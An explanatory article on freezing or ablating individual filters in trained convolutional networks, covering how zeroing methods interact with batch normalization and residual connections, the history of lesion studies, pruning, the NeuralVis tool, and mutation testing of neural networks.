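# Freezing convolutional filters to test what a trained network's prediction depends on

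## Convolutional filters and why one would disable them

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a series of layers, each of which applies many small arrays of numbers called filters. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the network's predictions match the labels on a large set of example images. Even if the trained network works very well, training doesn't show what any one filter contributes. One way to find out is to switch off a filter in the trained network, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes.

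Freezing a filter here means holding its contribution at a fixed value, usually zero, so that it no longer varies with the image. This is different from freezing weights, which means leaving them unchanged during further training. The visualisation tool NeuralVis lets users freeze filters. Mutation testing in software is a closely related technique, and researchers who study the internals of networks mostly call filter freezing ablation.

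### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the basic operation. A filter slides across the grid, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight in the filter by the number underneath it and adds up the products. Where there are several input grids, the filter has a separate slice of weights for each, and the layer adds the results together. For filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$, moving one step at a time, this gives

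$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\; x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

Here $x_c$ is input grid number $c$, $w_{k,c}$ is the slice of the filter for that grid, and $u$ and $v$ run over the filter's rows and columns. The bias $b_k$ is a single learned number that the layer adds at every position.

Suppose a 3×3 filter has −1 throughout its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column, with a bias of −1. Over a patch that is dark on the left (0) and bright on the right (1), the products of the weights and pixel values add up to 3, and adding the bias gives 2. Over an evenly lit patch, the products cancel and the result is −1. Over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right, the result is −4. So the filter gives a high number at one kind of vertical edge and a negative number elsewhere.

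Most of the networks discussed below then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$a_k(i,j) = \max\bigl(0,\; z_k(i,j)\bigr)$$

The resulting grid of activations $a_k$ is the filter's feature map. Because the same weights apply at every position, the map shows where in the image the pattern occurs. Pooling follows some layers and shrinks each map by replacing every small window, say 2×2, with its largest or average value.

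The next layer treats all these feature maps as its input grids. Writing $*$ for the sliding multiply-and-add, its filter number $m$ computes

$$z'_m = b'_m + \sum_{k} w'_{m,k} * a_k$$

Filter $k$ affects the rest of the network only through its own term in this sum, $w'_{m,k} * a_k$, so one can remove it without changing any other filter. But its term is only one of many. Each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 3×3×512 = 4,608 weights and adds up 512 incoming maps. The ReLU can also cancel the effect of removing a term. If the sum at some position is −4 with the term and −3 without it, the output there is zero either way.

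### Batch normalization and the final scores

Many networks insert a rescaling step between the convolution and the ReLU. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make training faster and more stable. For each feature map it subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma_k$ and a learned offset $\beta_k$:

$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{z_k - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_k$$

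The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ from the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored averages instead, so its output for an image depends on that image alone. The bias $b_k$ is redundant because subtracting the mean cancels it and $\beta_k$ supplies an offset instead. In a trained network, $\mu_k$, $\sigma_k^2$, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are constants, so the step is a fixed straight-line function. Given a map of zeros, it returns $\beta_k - \gamma_k\mu_k/\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}$ everywhere, which is usually not zero.

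At the end of the network stands a layer that produces one number per class, the logit $\ell_n$ for class $n$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_n = \frac{e^{\ell_n}}{\sum_{r} e^{\ell_r}}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest logit. Suppose an image gets logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car". Softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.88. If some change to the network lowers the cat logit to 4, the probability falls to about 0.72, but the prediction is still "cat". The prediction changes only when the cat logit drops below 3. Whether the output changed can therefore depend on whether one measures the logit, the probability or the predicted class, and experimenters have measured all three.

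### The networks and image sets

Most experiments on filters use a handful of well-known networks:

- LeNet is a small network from the 1990s for reading handwritten characters.
- AlexNet won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012 and made convolutional networks popular. Its first filters are 11×11 pixels and move four pixels at a time.
- VGG is the deeper design that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built from 3×3 filters. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and VGG-19 has 16, in each case with three fully connected layers on top.
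- ResNet, the subject of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), adds shortcuts. A block of layers outputs $F(x) + x$, so its input also travels past the block's filters unchanged.

The image sets are just as standard:

- MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels each, of which 10,000 are for testing.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks.
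- ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.
- Places has photographs of scenes. The version called Places365 sorts them into 365 classes, such as airfield or ski resort.

These older networks are no longer state of the art, but they remain useful for experiments. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), for example, used a 50-layer ResNet in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*.

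### Watching a filter and disabling it

The obvious way to learn what a filter does is to look at the images that activate it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this systematically for a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each filter (which they call a "unit"), they marked the regions of the test images where its activation was in the top 1% of its values. A separate segmentation model marked where 1,825 visual concepts appeared in the same images. They then scored each pairing of filter and concept by dividing the area where the two regions overlapped by the total area they covered, and labelled each filter with its highest-scoring concept.

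Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer was identified as an airplane detector. Its overlap score was only 9.0%, but on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The training data had labels for airfields, hangars and runways, but none for airplanes.

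That result is impressive, but it's a correlation. It shows when the unit is active without showing how that activity affects later layers. In the formula for the next layer, suppose a filter activates on every airplane and on nothing else, but all its outgoing weights $w'_{m,k}$ are zero. Its feature map still detects airplanes just as well, but no prediction depends on it. A real filter will seldom be completely unused, but the activations alone can't tell us how close it comes. Airplanes also tend to appear with runways and open sky, so the network might correctly predict "airfield" from those and make little use of the airplane filter. Bau and colleagues ask the same question about a unit that activates on trees, namely whether this is a spurious correlation or the unit has a causal role.

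A filter's activations also don't show the direction of its effect on the output. Melander and colleagues borrow a distinction from neuroscience between a unit's receptive field, the inputs it is sensitive to, and its projective field, its effect on the output. Activations reflect only the receptive field. After a ReLU no activation is negative, but a strongly active filter can lower a class's score as easily as raise it, depending on the weights that come after it.

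Disabling a filter tests whether the network's predictions depend on it. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero, without retraining or otherwise changing the network, then checked how well it could still recognise each class. The units whose removal most impaired recognition of "ski resort" were ones that matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. In this case, the labels from watching the units were consistent with the effects of disabling them, but the second experiment was needed to establish that.

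Melander and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if an activation shifted slightly, to estimate each channel's contribution to the top logit. They grouped channels that contributed together, did the same with plain activations for comparison, and then removed channels from the groups most closely tied to a given class. They could eliminate recognition of the class by removing fewer channels when they used contributions, so activation was the worse guide to which channels the network depended on. They regard contributions as a more principled starting point than activations followed by ablation, and they may be right, but they too removed channels and measured accuracy to show that their groups mattered.

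The approach has spread well beyond image filters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review of methods, describes causal interventions as a way to verify that a component contributes to the output. One common form replaces a component's activation with the value it had on a different input. The simplest form sets the activation to zero. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the usual reading of this test, which is much older than neural networks: if removing a neuron significantly harms performance on a task, the neuron counts as causally important for that task.

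### From brain lesions to "ablation"

In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away parts of the nervous systems of birds and rabbits and watched what the animals could still do. As he removed successive layers of the cerebellum, the animals stumbled as if drunk but seemed otherwise unaffected, so he concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. Franz Joseph Gall, an anatomist who had placed the sexual drive in the cerebellum largely on the evidence of skulls and necks, replied furiously (Eling and Finger, 2019, *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum as the Organ for the Reproductive Drive*).

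Flourens, not Gall, was right about the cerebellum, but Gall raised rather good objections to studying the brain by removing parts of it. He doubted that anyone could remove one part without harming its neighbours. He added that even a skilled surgeon cannot perform "exactly the same operation, two or three times in succession". And if a function disappears when a part is removed, that does not show that the part alone was responsible for it.

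The surgical objections do not apply to a network. A researcher can set one feature map to zero while leaving every other weight unchanged, repeat this on ten thousand images, and undo it afterwards. The last objection, which does not concern surgery, still applies.

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) traces the study of brain damage from Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke in the nineteenth century to the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue including most of the hippocampus. For a long time such cases were the gold standard for showing that a region was necessary for some ability. But a patient may have had other problems before the injury, and a damaged brain reorganises itself. A more serious problem is that the brain can often produce the same result in more than one way, a property known as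 degeneracy. A region may normally support an ability without being necessary for it, because another region can take over.

Networks avoid some of these problems. The intact network is always available for comparison on the same images, whereas *Structure–function relationships across scales* points out that doctors often have no data on a patient from before the lesion. A network also doesn't adapt to the damage unless someone retrains it. Degeneracy can still occur, because nothing about training prevents two filters from doing much the same job.

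Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" (from the Latin for "carried away") into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition systems. Engineers had built every component of these systems but could not say how much each one contributed, so Newell proposed removing components. By the late 1980s, AI researchers had noticed that many programs stopped working when a part was removed, and in those cases they advised replacing the part with a deliberately crude substitute. In machine learning today, an "ablation study" often means retraining a system without some design feature. The narrower sense that matters for filters is removing them from a network that is already trained, without changing anything else.

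Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, made the debt to neuroscience explicit. They zeroed the weights and biases of groups of filters in VGG-19 and measured the effect on ImageNet accuracy. They also distinguished this from pruning, which removes filters too, but for the sake of a smaller and faster network that performs as well as before. And they showed why retraining would spoil the measurement. After they removed a quarter of the filters in either of the two most sensitive layers, a single further pass through the training data brought the accuracy back to within one percentage point of the original. (They scored an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.)

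Their simplest experiment used a small network with no convolutional filters, trained on MNIST to 94.6% accuracy, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4. These results may not show that the network depended on unit 12 and hardly used unit 6, let alone what unit 12 was for. Gall would have objected to those conclusions, and his objection needs an answer for filters as well as brains. What can someone conclude about a filter from whether the prediction changes when they disable it?

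## What freezing a filter does to the network

How freezing a filter affects a network depends partly on how researchers disable the filter. They have used several methods that sound interchangeable but have different effects in many networks.

In the intact network, filter $k$ turns each image $x$ into a feature map $a_k(x)$. Freezing the filter means putting a fixed grid of numbers $c_k$ in place of that map, the same for every image, while keeping all the other weights. Filter number $m$ in the next layer then computes

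$$z'_m = b'_m + w'_{m,k} * c_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w'_{m,j} * a_j(x)$$

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, also require that the frozen value no longer depend on the input. Most researchers set $c_k$ to zero, which removes the middle term. Setting it to any other constant also counts as freezing, though it may damage the network more or less than zero does.

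When $c_k = 0$, freezing filter $k$ changes the next layer's sum by $-w'_{m,k} * a_k(x)$. The edge filter described earlier gives 2 at a dark-to-bright edge and, after the ReLU, 0 over an evenly lit patch. If a filter in the next layer multiplies that activation by 0.5, freezing the edge filter lowers the sum by 1 at the edge and leaves it unchanged over the evenly lit patch. On an image with no such edges, freezing the filter changes nothing, even if predictions on other images depend heavily on it.

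Freezing a filter leaves the weights in the rest of the network unchanged, but later layers apply those weights to different inputs, so their activations can change too, all the way up to the logits. The reverse intervention, which Melander and colleagues call preservation, disables every channel in a layer except a chosen few.

### Freezing weights during training

In *ExplainFix*, Gaudio, Faloutsos and colleagues (2023) used the other kind of freezing, which leaves weights unchanged during training. They fixed every spatial filter (every filter wider than a single pixel) at its starting value and trained only the rest of the network. On two sets of medical images, the resulting networks matched or beat the accuracy of fully trained ones.

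A filter with frozen weights still slides over each image and produces a different map for each one, and the trainable layers can learn to use those maps. This is why the networks in *ExplainFix* worked. Holding the outputs of all those filters constant instead would make the network give the same prediction for every image.

### NeuralVis

*NeuralVis* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2019) is a visualisation tool for software engineers who test and debug neural networks. It runs in a web browser, loads models made with the Keras library and draws their layers in three dimensions. Engineers can compare how two inputs pass through the network, such as an image and a version altered to fool the network. They can also freeze filters by clicking on them.

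Zhang and colleagues write the output of layer $i$ as an activation function $f_i$ applied to a weighted sum of incoming maps and a bias. To freeze channel $k$, they leave out its term:

$$f_i\Bigl(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_{ij}\,\mathit{output}_{i-1,j} + \sum_{j=k+1}^{m} w_{ij}\,\mathit{output}_{i-1,j},\; b_i\Bigr)$$

This is the formula from the start of this section with $c_k = 0$. (Their text places the frozen filter in layer $i$, but the missing term is a map from layer $i-1$, so the filter must belong to that earlier layer.)

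The algorithm, called mutate_output, takes a trained model, one input and a list of filters to freeze. It works through the network as follows:

1. Extract the list of layers from the model.
2. Compute the first layer's output for the given input.
3. Prepare the input for the next layer by replacing the map of each frozen filter with zeros.
4. Store the first layer's output as it was before the zeros went in.
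5. Do the same for each later layer, then return all the stored outputs.

Because of step 4, the stored results still include the frozen filter's map, but the later layers are computed without it. The tool greys out the frozen filters on screen and redraws the layers after them, so the user can follow the change through the network.

The algorithm passes each layer only the output of the layer before it. This works for LeNet and VGG, but not for a ResNet, which has shortcut connections. In Keras, batch normalization is usually a separate layer, so freezing a filter in the convolutional layer before it would send zeros into the normalization, which can make them nonzero.

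NeuralVis also shows the effect on only one input at a time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of input matters a great deal. With freezing, a user who picks an image that doesn't activate the filter will see no change and might wrongly conclude that the filter is useless.

To evaluate the tool, they recruited ten master's students in software engineering and gave them an hour to complete four tasks on their own laptops:

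- describe the structure of two networks, a LeNet trained on MNIST and a VGG-12 trained on CIFAR-10;
- draw some inputs by hand and have LeNet classify them;
- describe how LeNet's intermediate outputs differed between two inputs;
- highlight the features of an image that determined VGG-12's prediction.

All ten participants finished in time. They reported that "they can tell the feature that influences the final output", and marked some filters as important and others as useless. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the tool gives engineers an intuition for which neurons matter.

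The study doesn't support a claim that strong. Nobody did the same tasks without NeuralVis or with a different tool, so we can't tell how much it helped. Nobody checked the students' answers against a known right answer either, and ten people could all feel that they had found the decisive feature and be wrong. A better test would have used a network in which the experimenters already knew which filters a prediction depended on, then compared the answers of students with and without the tool.

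The study also provides very little evidence about freezing, since none of the four tasks required it. In the interviews afterwards, participants singled out the feature for comparing two inputs. NeuralVis was a tool demonstration, though, with a ten-minute slot at the software engineering conference ASE (2019), and small user studies are normal for those.

### Four ways to disable a filter

One way to freeze a filter is to leave its term out of the next layer's computation, as in the NeuralVis equation. Morcos and colleagues instead clamped the filter's whole feature map to zero. They stressed that they did this "in activation space, rather than weight space", meaning they overwrote the filter's output and left its weights unchanged.

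In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues set the filter's weights and bias to zero so that it would contribute nothing to the prediction for any image. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan disabled a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, according to a footnote in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). They used a GoogLeNet, a network that runs filters of several sizes side by side.

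In a plain convolutional layer followed by a ReLU, all four methods have the same effect. Clamping the filter's activation map to zero makes its term in the next layer zero, which is equivalent to leaving the term out. Setting the weights and bias to zero makes $z_k = 0$ everywhere, and the ReLU returns $\max(0, 0) = 0$. Setting the bias to minus infinity makes $z_k$ minus infinity for every image, which the ReLU also turns into zero.

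This depends on the ReLU. Some older networks use the sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. In those networks, a filter with zero weights and bias would output 0.5 everywhere, while one with a bias of minus infinity would output 0.

### How batch normalization changes the result

Setting a filter's weights and bias to zero makes it output a map of zeros, which batch normalization usually changes to a nonzero constant, as described earlier.

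Suppose the filter's stored mean is −0.6, its standard deviation is 0.5, its scale is 1 and its offset is 0.1. The normalized value is

$$1 \times \frac{0 - (-0.6)}{0.5} + 0.1 = 1.3$$

The ReLU leaves 1.3 unchanged, so the "removed" filter now outputs 1.3 at every position of every image. In the intact network, it would output only 0.1 at a position where the convolution gives its average value of −0.6. The filter's output no longer depends on the image, so it is frozen, but at a fairly high value that nobody chose. If the next layer has a 3×3 slice of weights for this filter, all equal to 0.1, the frozen filter adds 9 × 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.17 to the sum at most positions.

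Clamping the activations after the ReLU avoids the problem, and so does leaving out the term in the next layer. A bias of minus infinity also works if the scale is positive. But the scale is learned and can be negative, which turns minus infinity into plus infinity and ruins the computation.

Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2022) point out in *Domino Saliency Metrics* that batch normalization can turn a zero input into a nonzero output unless its biases are also set to zero. Zeroing the biases may not be enough. In the example, setting only the offset to zero still leaves an output of 1.2 because of the stored mean. The scale has to be zero as well, and Persand and colleagues ultimately assume that all of a removed channel's normalization parameters are zero.

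The same instruction can even give different results in two copies of a network that compute exactly the same function. As *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains, engineers often fold batch normalization into the preceding convolution after training to make the network faster. If the convolution has no bias of its own, the folded filter has

$$\hat{w}_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sigma_k}\,w_k, \qquad \hat{b}_k = \beta_k - \frac{\gamma_k\,\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

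where $\sigma_k$ is the stored standard deviation, including the small constant $\epsilon$. With the numbers above, the folded bias is 1.3. Setting the folded weights and bias to zero gives an output of 0, as intended. Doing the same to the convolution in the unfolded network gives 1.3, because the constant is still there in the normalization step.

Zhou and colleagues tested an ordinary AlexNet, a ResNet with 18 layers, and an AlexNet with batch normalization added. Their description of the method doesn't mention the normalization parameters. Unless they set those to zero too, some of the "ablated" units were sending a nonzero constant. This doesn't affect most of their results, which come from the ordinary AlexNet. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) explicitly describes one experiment that sets only the filter weights to zero and a variant that also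 sets the normalization's scale and offset to zero.

Freezing a filter can also disrupt normalization in later layers, even if the filter's output is zero. Those layers normalize using averages stored during training, when the filter was still active. If the filter's term added 0.5 on average to a sum with a standard deviation of 1, removing it shifts the normalized map by half a standard deviation, including at positions where the filter gave no useful information about the image.

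*Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) describes a common remedy called recalibration, in which a set of images is run through the altered network to recompute the averages without changing any learned weights. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025), a MobileNet network with 80% of its weights removed regained much of its accuracy this way, and 6,400 images were enough. That experiment removed individual weights throughout the network, so it doesn't show how much recalibration matters for a single frozen filter. Recalibration also changes constants in layers that the experimenter meant to leave alone, so it may be best to measure the damage both with and without it. If most of the damage disappears after recalibration, it probably came from the shift in averages.

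### Residual connections

In a ResNet, the filter and the channel it writes to are different things. At the end of a block in the original design, the network adds the output $F_k$ of the block's last filter number $k$ to the value $x_k$ that arrives through the shortcut, and then applies a ReLU:

$$r_k = \max(0,\; F_k + x_k)$$

If the filter is frozen at $F_k = 0$, the channel still carries $x_k$, which varies with the image. In the 50-layer ResNet that Morcos and colleagues tested, six blocks in one part of the network each add their output to the same 1,024 channels. Freezing one filter at the end of one of these blocks removes only one of several contributions to its channel.

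Suppose the shortcut carries 2 at some position and the filter contributes −0.5, so the channel's value is 1.5. The table below gives the results of the four methods in this case and in the two simpler ones, using the same normalization constants as before.

| Method | Used by | Convolution and ReLU | With batch normalization | At the end of a residual block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the term in the next layer | Zhang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 for the next convolution, but 1.5 continues along the shortcut |
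| Clamp activations to zero | Morcos and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 2 if clamped before the addition, 0 if clamped after it |
| Set weights and bias to zero | Zhou and colleagues | 0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Set bias to minus infinity | Dhamdhere and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clamping the filter's own output to zero makes the channel more active, because the filter was lowering the channel's value. Setting the bias to minus infinity silences the whole channel, including whatever earlier blocks added to it, because the ReLU comes after the addition. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not have this problem, since a GoogLeNet has no residual additions. Leaving out the term in the next convolution removes too little, because later blocks still receive the filter's contribution through the shortcut.

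Clamping the filter's output after the normalization but before the addition tests the filter itself. Clamping after the addition tests everything the channel contains at that point, and later blocks can still add to the channel. This distinction doesn't apply to filters earlier in a block, because only the next convolution in the block uses their maps.

### Deleting the filter

A frozen filter stays in the network and takes just as long to compute, whereas pruning physically removes the filter. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) deleted the filter, its feature map, its batch normalization weights and the weights that each filter in the next layer applied to that map. They then copied the remaining weights into a smaller network. In the last part of VGG-16, where consecutive layers have 512 filters each, deleting one filter removes its own 4,608 weights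 and another 4,608 from the next layer.

In a plain chain of layers, deleting a filter has exactly the same effect on the network's output as freezing its activations at zero. If the filter is frozen at another constant, deleting it without other changes would alter the output. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) address this for fully connected networks in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*. A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights can still output a constant because of its bias. Before deleting the neuron, they multiply this constant by each outgoing weight and add the result to the bias of the neuron that weight connects to.

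For convolutional networks, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, add up all the weights in the next layer's slice and multiply the total by the constant. They add the result to the next layer's bias or, if that layer has batch normalization, subtract it from the stored mean. In the example above, the result would be 1.17.

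Ye and colleagues' correction is exact only if the network doesn't pad its feature maps. Many networks surround each map with a border of zeros so that filters can be centred on the outermost positions. Along an edge, only six of the nine weights in a 3×3 slice fall on the constant 1.3, so the frozen filter contributes 0.78. In a corner it contributes 0.52. Adding 1.17 everywhere is slightly wrong around the border, and they rely on further training to correct the error.

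Discarding leftover constants often has little effect on accuracy, but it can matter in a heavily pruned network. *Leveraging Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tessier, Gripon and colleagues, 2022) compared pruned networks before and after discarding these constants. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, but in a ResNet-50 with 60% of its filters pruned, it fell from 66.05% to 63.48%. The unpruned network's accuracy was 75.7%.

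Residual connections make deletion harder too. If a filter at the end of a block is deleted but the shortcut still supplies the same channel, the channels of the two sets of maps no longer match and can't be added directly. Li and colleagues solved this by choosing which shortcut channels to prune and then deleting the matching filters in the block. Tessier and colleagues replaced the addition with an operation that lets a channel through when the matching one is missing. Only their approach can delete a filter and keep what the shortcut contributes to its channel, which freezing also keeps.

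### Retraining after removal

Pruning usually includes retraining, a step that freezing leaves out. Li and colleagues removed the filters with the smallest weights from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting its parameters by 64%, and trained it for another 40 passes through the data. Its error rate went from 6.75% before pruning to 6.60% after retraining.

As in the experiment by Meyes and colleagues, retraining hides how much the original network used the deleted filters, so the result shows only that a much smaller network can do the task.

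Some researchers go further and train a network without the component from the start. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured how much the results can differ from those of removing the component after training. The study used convolutional networks that worked on simulated genetic sequences instead of images, and Tian removed whole blocks of filters. Removing the blocks from the trained network lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points. Networks trained without them were only 4.2 points less accurate than the full network, so removal after training made the blocks look 8.3 times as important.

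Tian traced most of this gap to the type of normalization. Each normalization layer in these networks computed new averages over the whole sequence for each input, so it also passed along information about distant positions. Removing a block also removed its normalization layers. Networks trained without the blocks could get the same information from their remaining normalization layers, but the trained network had no chance to adapt. When Tian used ordinary batch normalization with stored averages, removal overstated the harm of doing without the blocks by a factor of only 1.3.

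Tian says that removing a component with retraining and removing it without retraining "answer different questions". Removal without retraining is the right choice if it takes away only the component. Clamping a single feature map to zero in a network with stored averages nearly meets that condition.

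## The frozen network as a mutant in software testing

A network with a frozen filter is a copy of a working program with one deliberate change. Software engineers call such a copy a mutant. They have made mutants of ordinary programs since the 1970s, mostly to find out how good their tests are.

### Mutation testing of ordinary programs

Suppose a shop's program computes a bill as price plus delivery. A mutation tool changes the plus to a minus and reruns the tests that the original program passed. One test has a price of 20 and free delivery, so the correct bill is 20. The mutant also returns 20 and survives. Another test has the same price and a delivery charge of 5, so the correct bill is 25. The mutant returns 15 and the test fails, which engineers call killing the mutant.

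The tool does this for many small changes. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that some test could kill. Tests with a low score would probably miss real bugs too.

Some mutants are impossible to kill. If a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one while i < 10, changing the condition to i ≠ 10 does not change the output. Testers try to leave such mutants, called equivalent mutants, out of the score, but this is hard to do reliably because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

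The link between these artificial changes and real bugs depends on two hypotheses, which Panichella and Liem discuss in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so their mistakes resemble small changes. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests that catch simple mistakes also catch most complicated ones.

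### MuNN and DeepMutation

In 2018 two groups separately applied the idea to trained networks. One of them, Shen and colleagues, built MuNN, from which NeuralVis later took its idea of freezing filters. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists MuNN's five operators, or rules for making a mutant:

- delete a neuron in the input layer;
- delete one or more hidden neurons;
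- change one or more activation functions;
- change one or more biases;
- change a weight.

The other group, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, proposed eight operators that alter the training data or training program, after which the network has to be trained again. They added eight "model-level" operators that alter a network after training:

| Operator | Change to the trained network |
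|---|---|
| Gaussian Fuzzing | Adds random noise to weights |
| Weight Shuffling | Shuffles a neuron's incoming weights |
| Neuron Effect Blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero |
| Neuron Activation Inverse | Flips the sign of a neuron's value before the activation function |
| Neuron Switch | Swaps two neurons in the same layer |
| Layer Deactivation | Removes the effect of a layer |
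| Layer Addition | Adds or duplicates a layer |
| Activation Function Removal | Removes the activation function from a whole layer |

Neuron Effect Blocking is the mutation operator closest to freezing a filter. In a convolutional layer, testers generally treat each filter as one neuron. For example, Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, count a layer with four filters as four neurons. Setting a filter's outgoing weights to zero removes its term from the next layer's sum, as NeuralVis does.

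In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) instead implement the operator by setting the neuron's own weights and bias to zero. The result was the same because their networks had no batch normalization.

DeepMutation also normally blocks randomly picked neurons rather than one chosen filter, and Ma and colleagues had it pick 1% of the neurons in their experiments. The standard LeNet-5 has 22 filters and 214 fully connected units, so a typical mutant would have two or three blocked neurons, usually none of them filters.

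### Working out a mutation score

A large set of test images will almost always contain at least one that a mutant gets wrong. If a single error were enough, nearly every test set would get a nearly perfect score. Ma and colleagues therefore count classes. A test set kills class $c$ of a mutant if it contains an image of $c$ that the original network classifies correctly and the mutant does not. The score is

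$$\frac{\sum_{m} \text{number of classes killed in mutant } m}{\text{number of mutants} \times \text{number of classes}}$$

For example, we could freeze each filter in turn in a network with four filters and three classes. The test set has ten images each of cats, dogs and cars, and the intact network classifies them all correctly.

| Frozen filter | Cats wrong | Dogs wrong | Cars wrong | Classes killed |
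|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test set kills two of the four mutants, so the ordinary score is 0.5. The class-based score is 3/(4 × 3) = 0.25. Deleting all the dog pictures leaves the ordinary score at 0.5 but lowers the class-based score to 2/12, or about 0.17.

Ma and colleagues checked their method by comparing balanced test sets with sets in which about 80% of the images came from one class. They used two networks trained on MNIST and one trained on CIFAR-10. The balanced sets scored higher every time. This was a fairly easy check, since the score counts classes and should fall when most classes have few images. But the mutants' average error rate, which doesn't count classes, was also higher on the balanced sets. With 1,000 test images on the CIFAR-10 network, for example, model-level mutants got 11.5%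 of the balanced set wrong and 9.0% of the unbalanced one.

### Testing the images or studying the network

The same mutants can help determine both whether a set of images is good enough to expose a change in the network and what a particular prediction relies on. The results for both fit in one grid, with a row for each frozen filter, a column for each image, and a mark wherever freezing the filter changes the label the network gives the image.

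A tester looks for rows with no marks, because they suggest that the test set is missing some kind of image, and it doesn't much matter which filters those rows belong to. Someone who wants to know what the network relied on for one image reads down that image's column to see which filters are marked. They can also do this for an image that the network got wrong. A tester would leave that image out, because a test has to pass on the original program before it can kill a mutant.

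Testers care about the first question, so they make choices that would be harmful for the second. Ma and colleagues discarded any mutant that misclassified more than 20% of the test images, because almost any test set could kill it. A filter whose freezing ruined the network would be the most interesting one to study, but DeepMutation would discard that mutant.

Random selection causes a similar conflict. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used Neuron Effect Blocking to make 20 mutants of the same MNIST network. For 33% of the training images, some mutants were right and others wrong. They treat this as instability and average over more mutants until the accuracy estimate settles. The mutants differ because the tool blocked different neurons in each, so averaging steadies the score but discards the information about which neurons mattered.

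Kim and colleagues also object that complete blocking is too crude. They measured how far each operator's mutation score fell when they removed the images the network was least sure about from the test set. For Neuron Effect Blocking on MNIST, it fell by only 1.15%, so these mutants were little use for telling a strong test set from a weak one. Their alternative multiplies a neuron's outgoing weights by $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ blocks it completely, and searches for the mildest change that the tests can still detect. With this operator, the score fell by 100%. Varying $\lambda$ for a filter could similarly show how much of the filter's contribution a prediction can lose before the label changes.

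### When freezing a filter changes nothing

An unmarked row in the grid might belong to an equivalent mutant, and for some filters this can be proved. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the edge filter from earlier, which has a bias of −1, gives at most 2 before the ReLU. With a bias of −3, it would give at most 0, so the ReLU would output zero everywhere on every possible image, and freezing the filter at zero would produce an equivalent mutant. Freezing a filter whose outgoing weights are all zero would also produce one.

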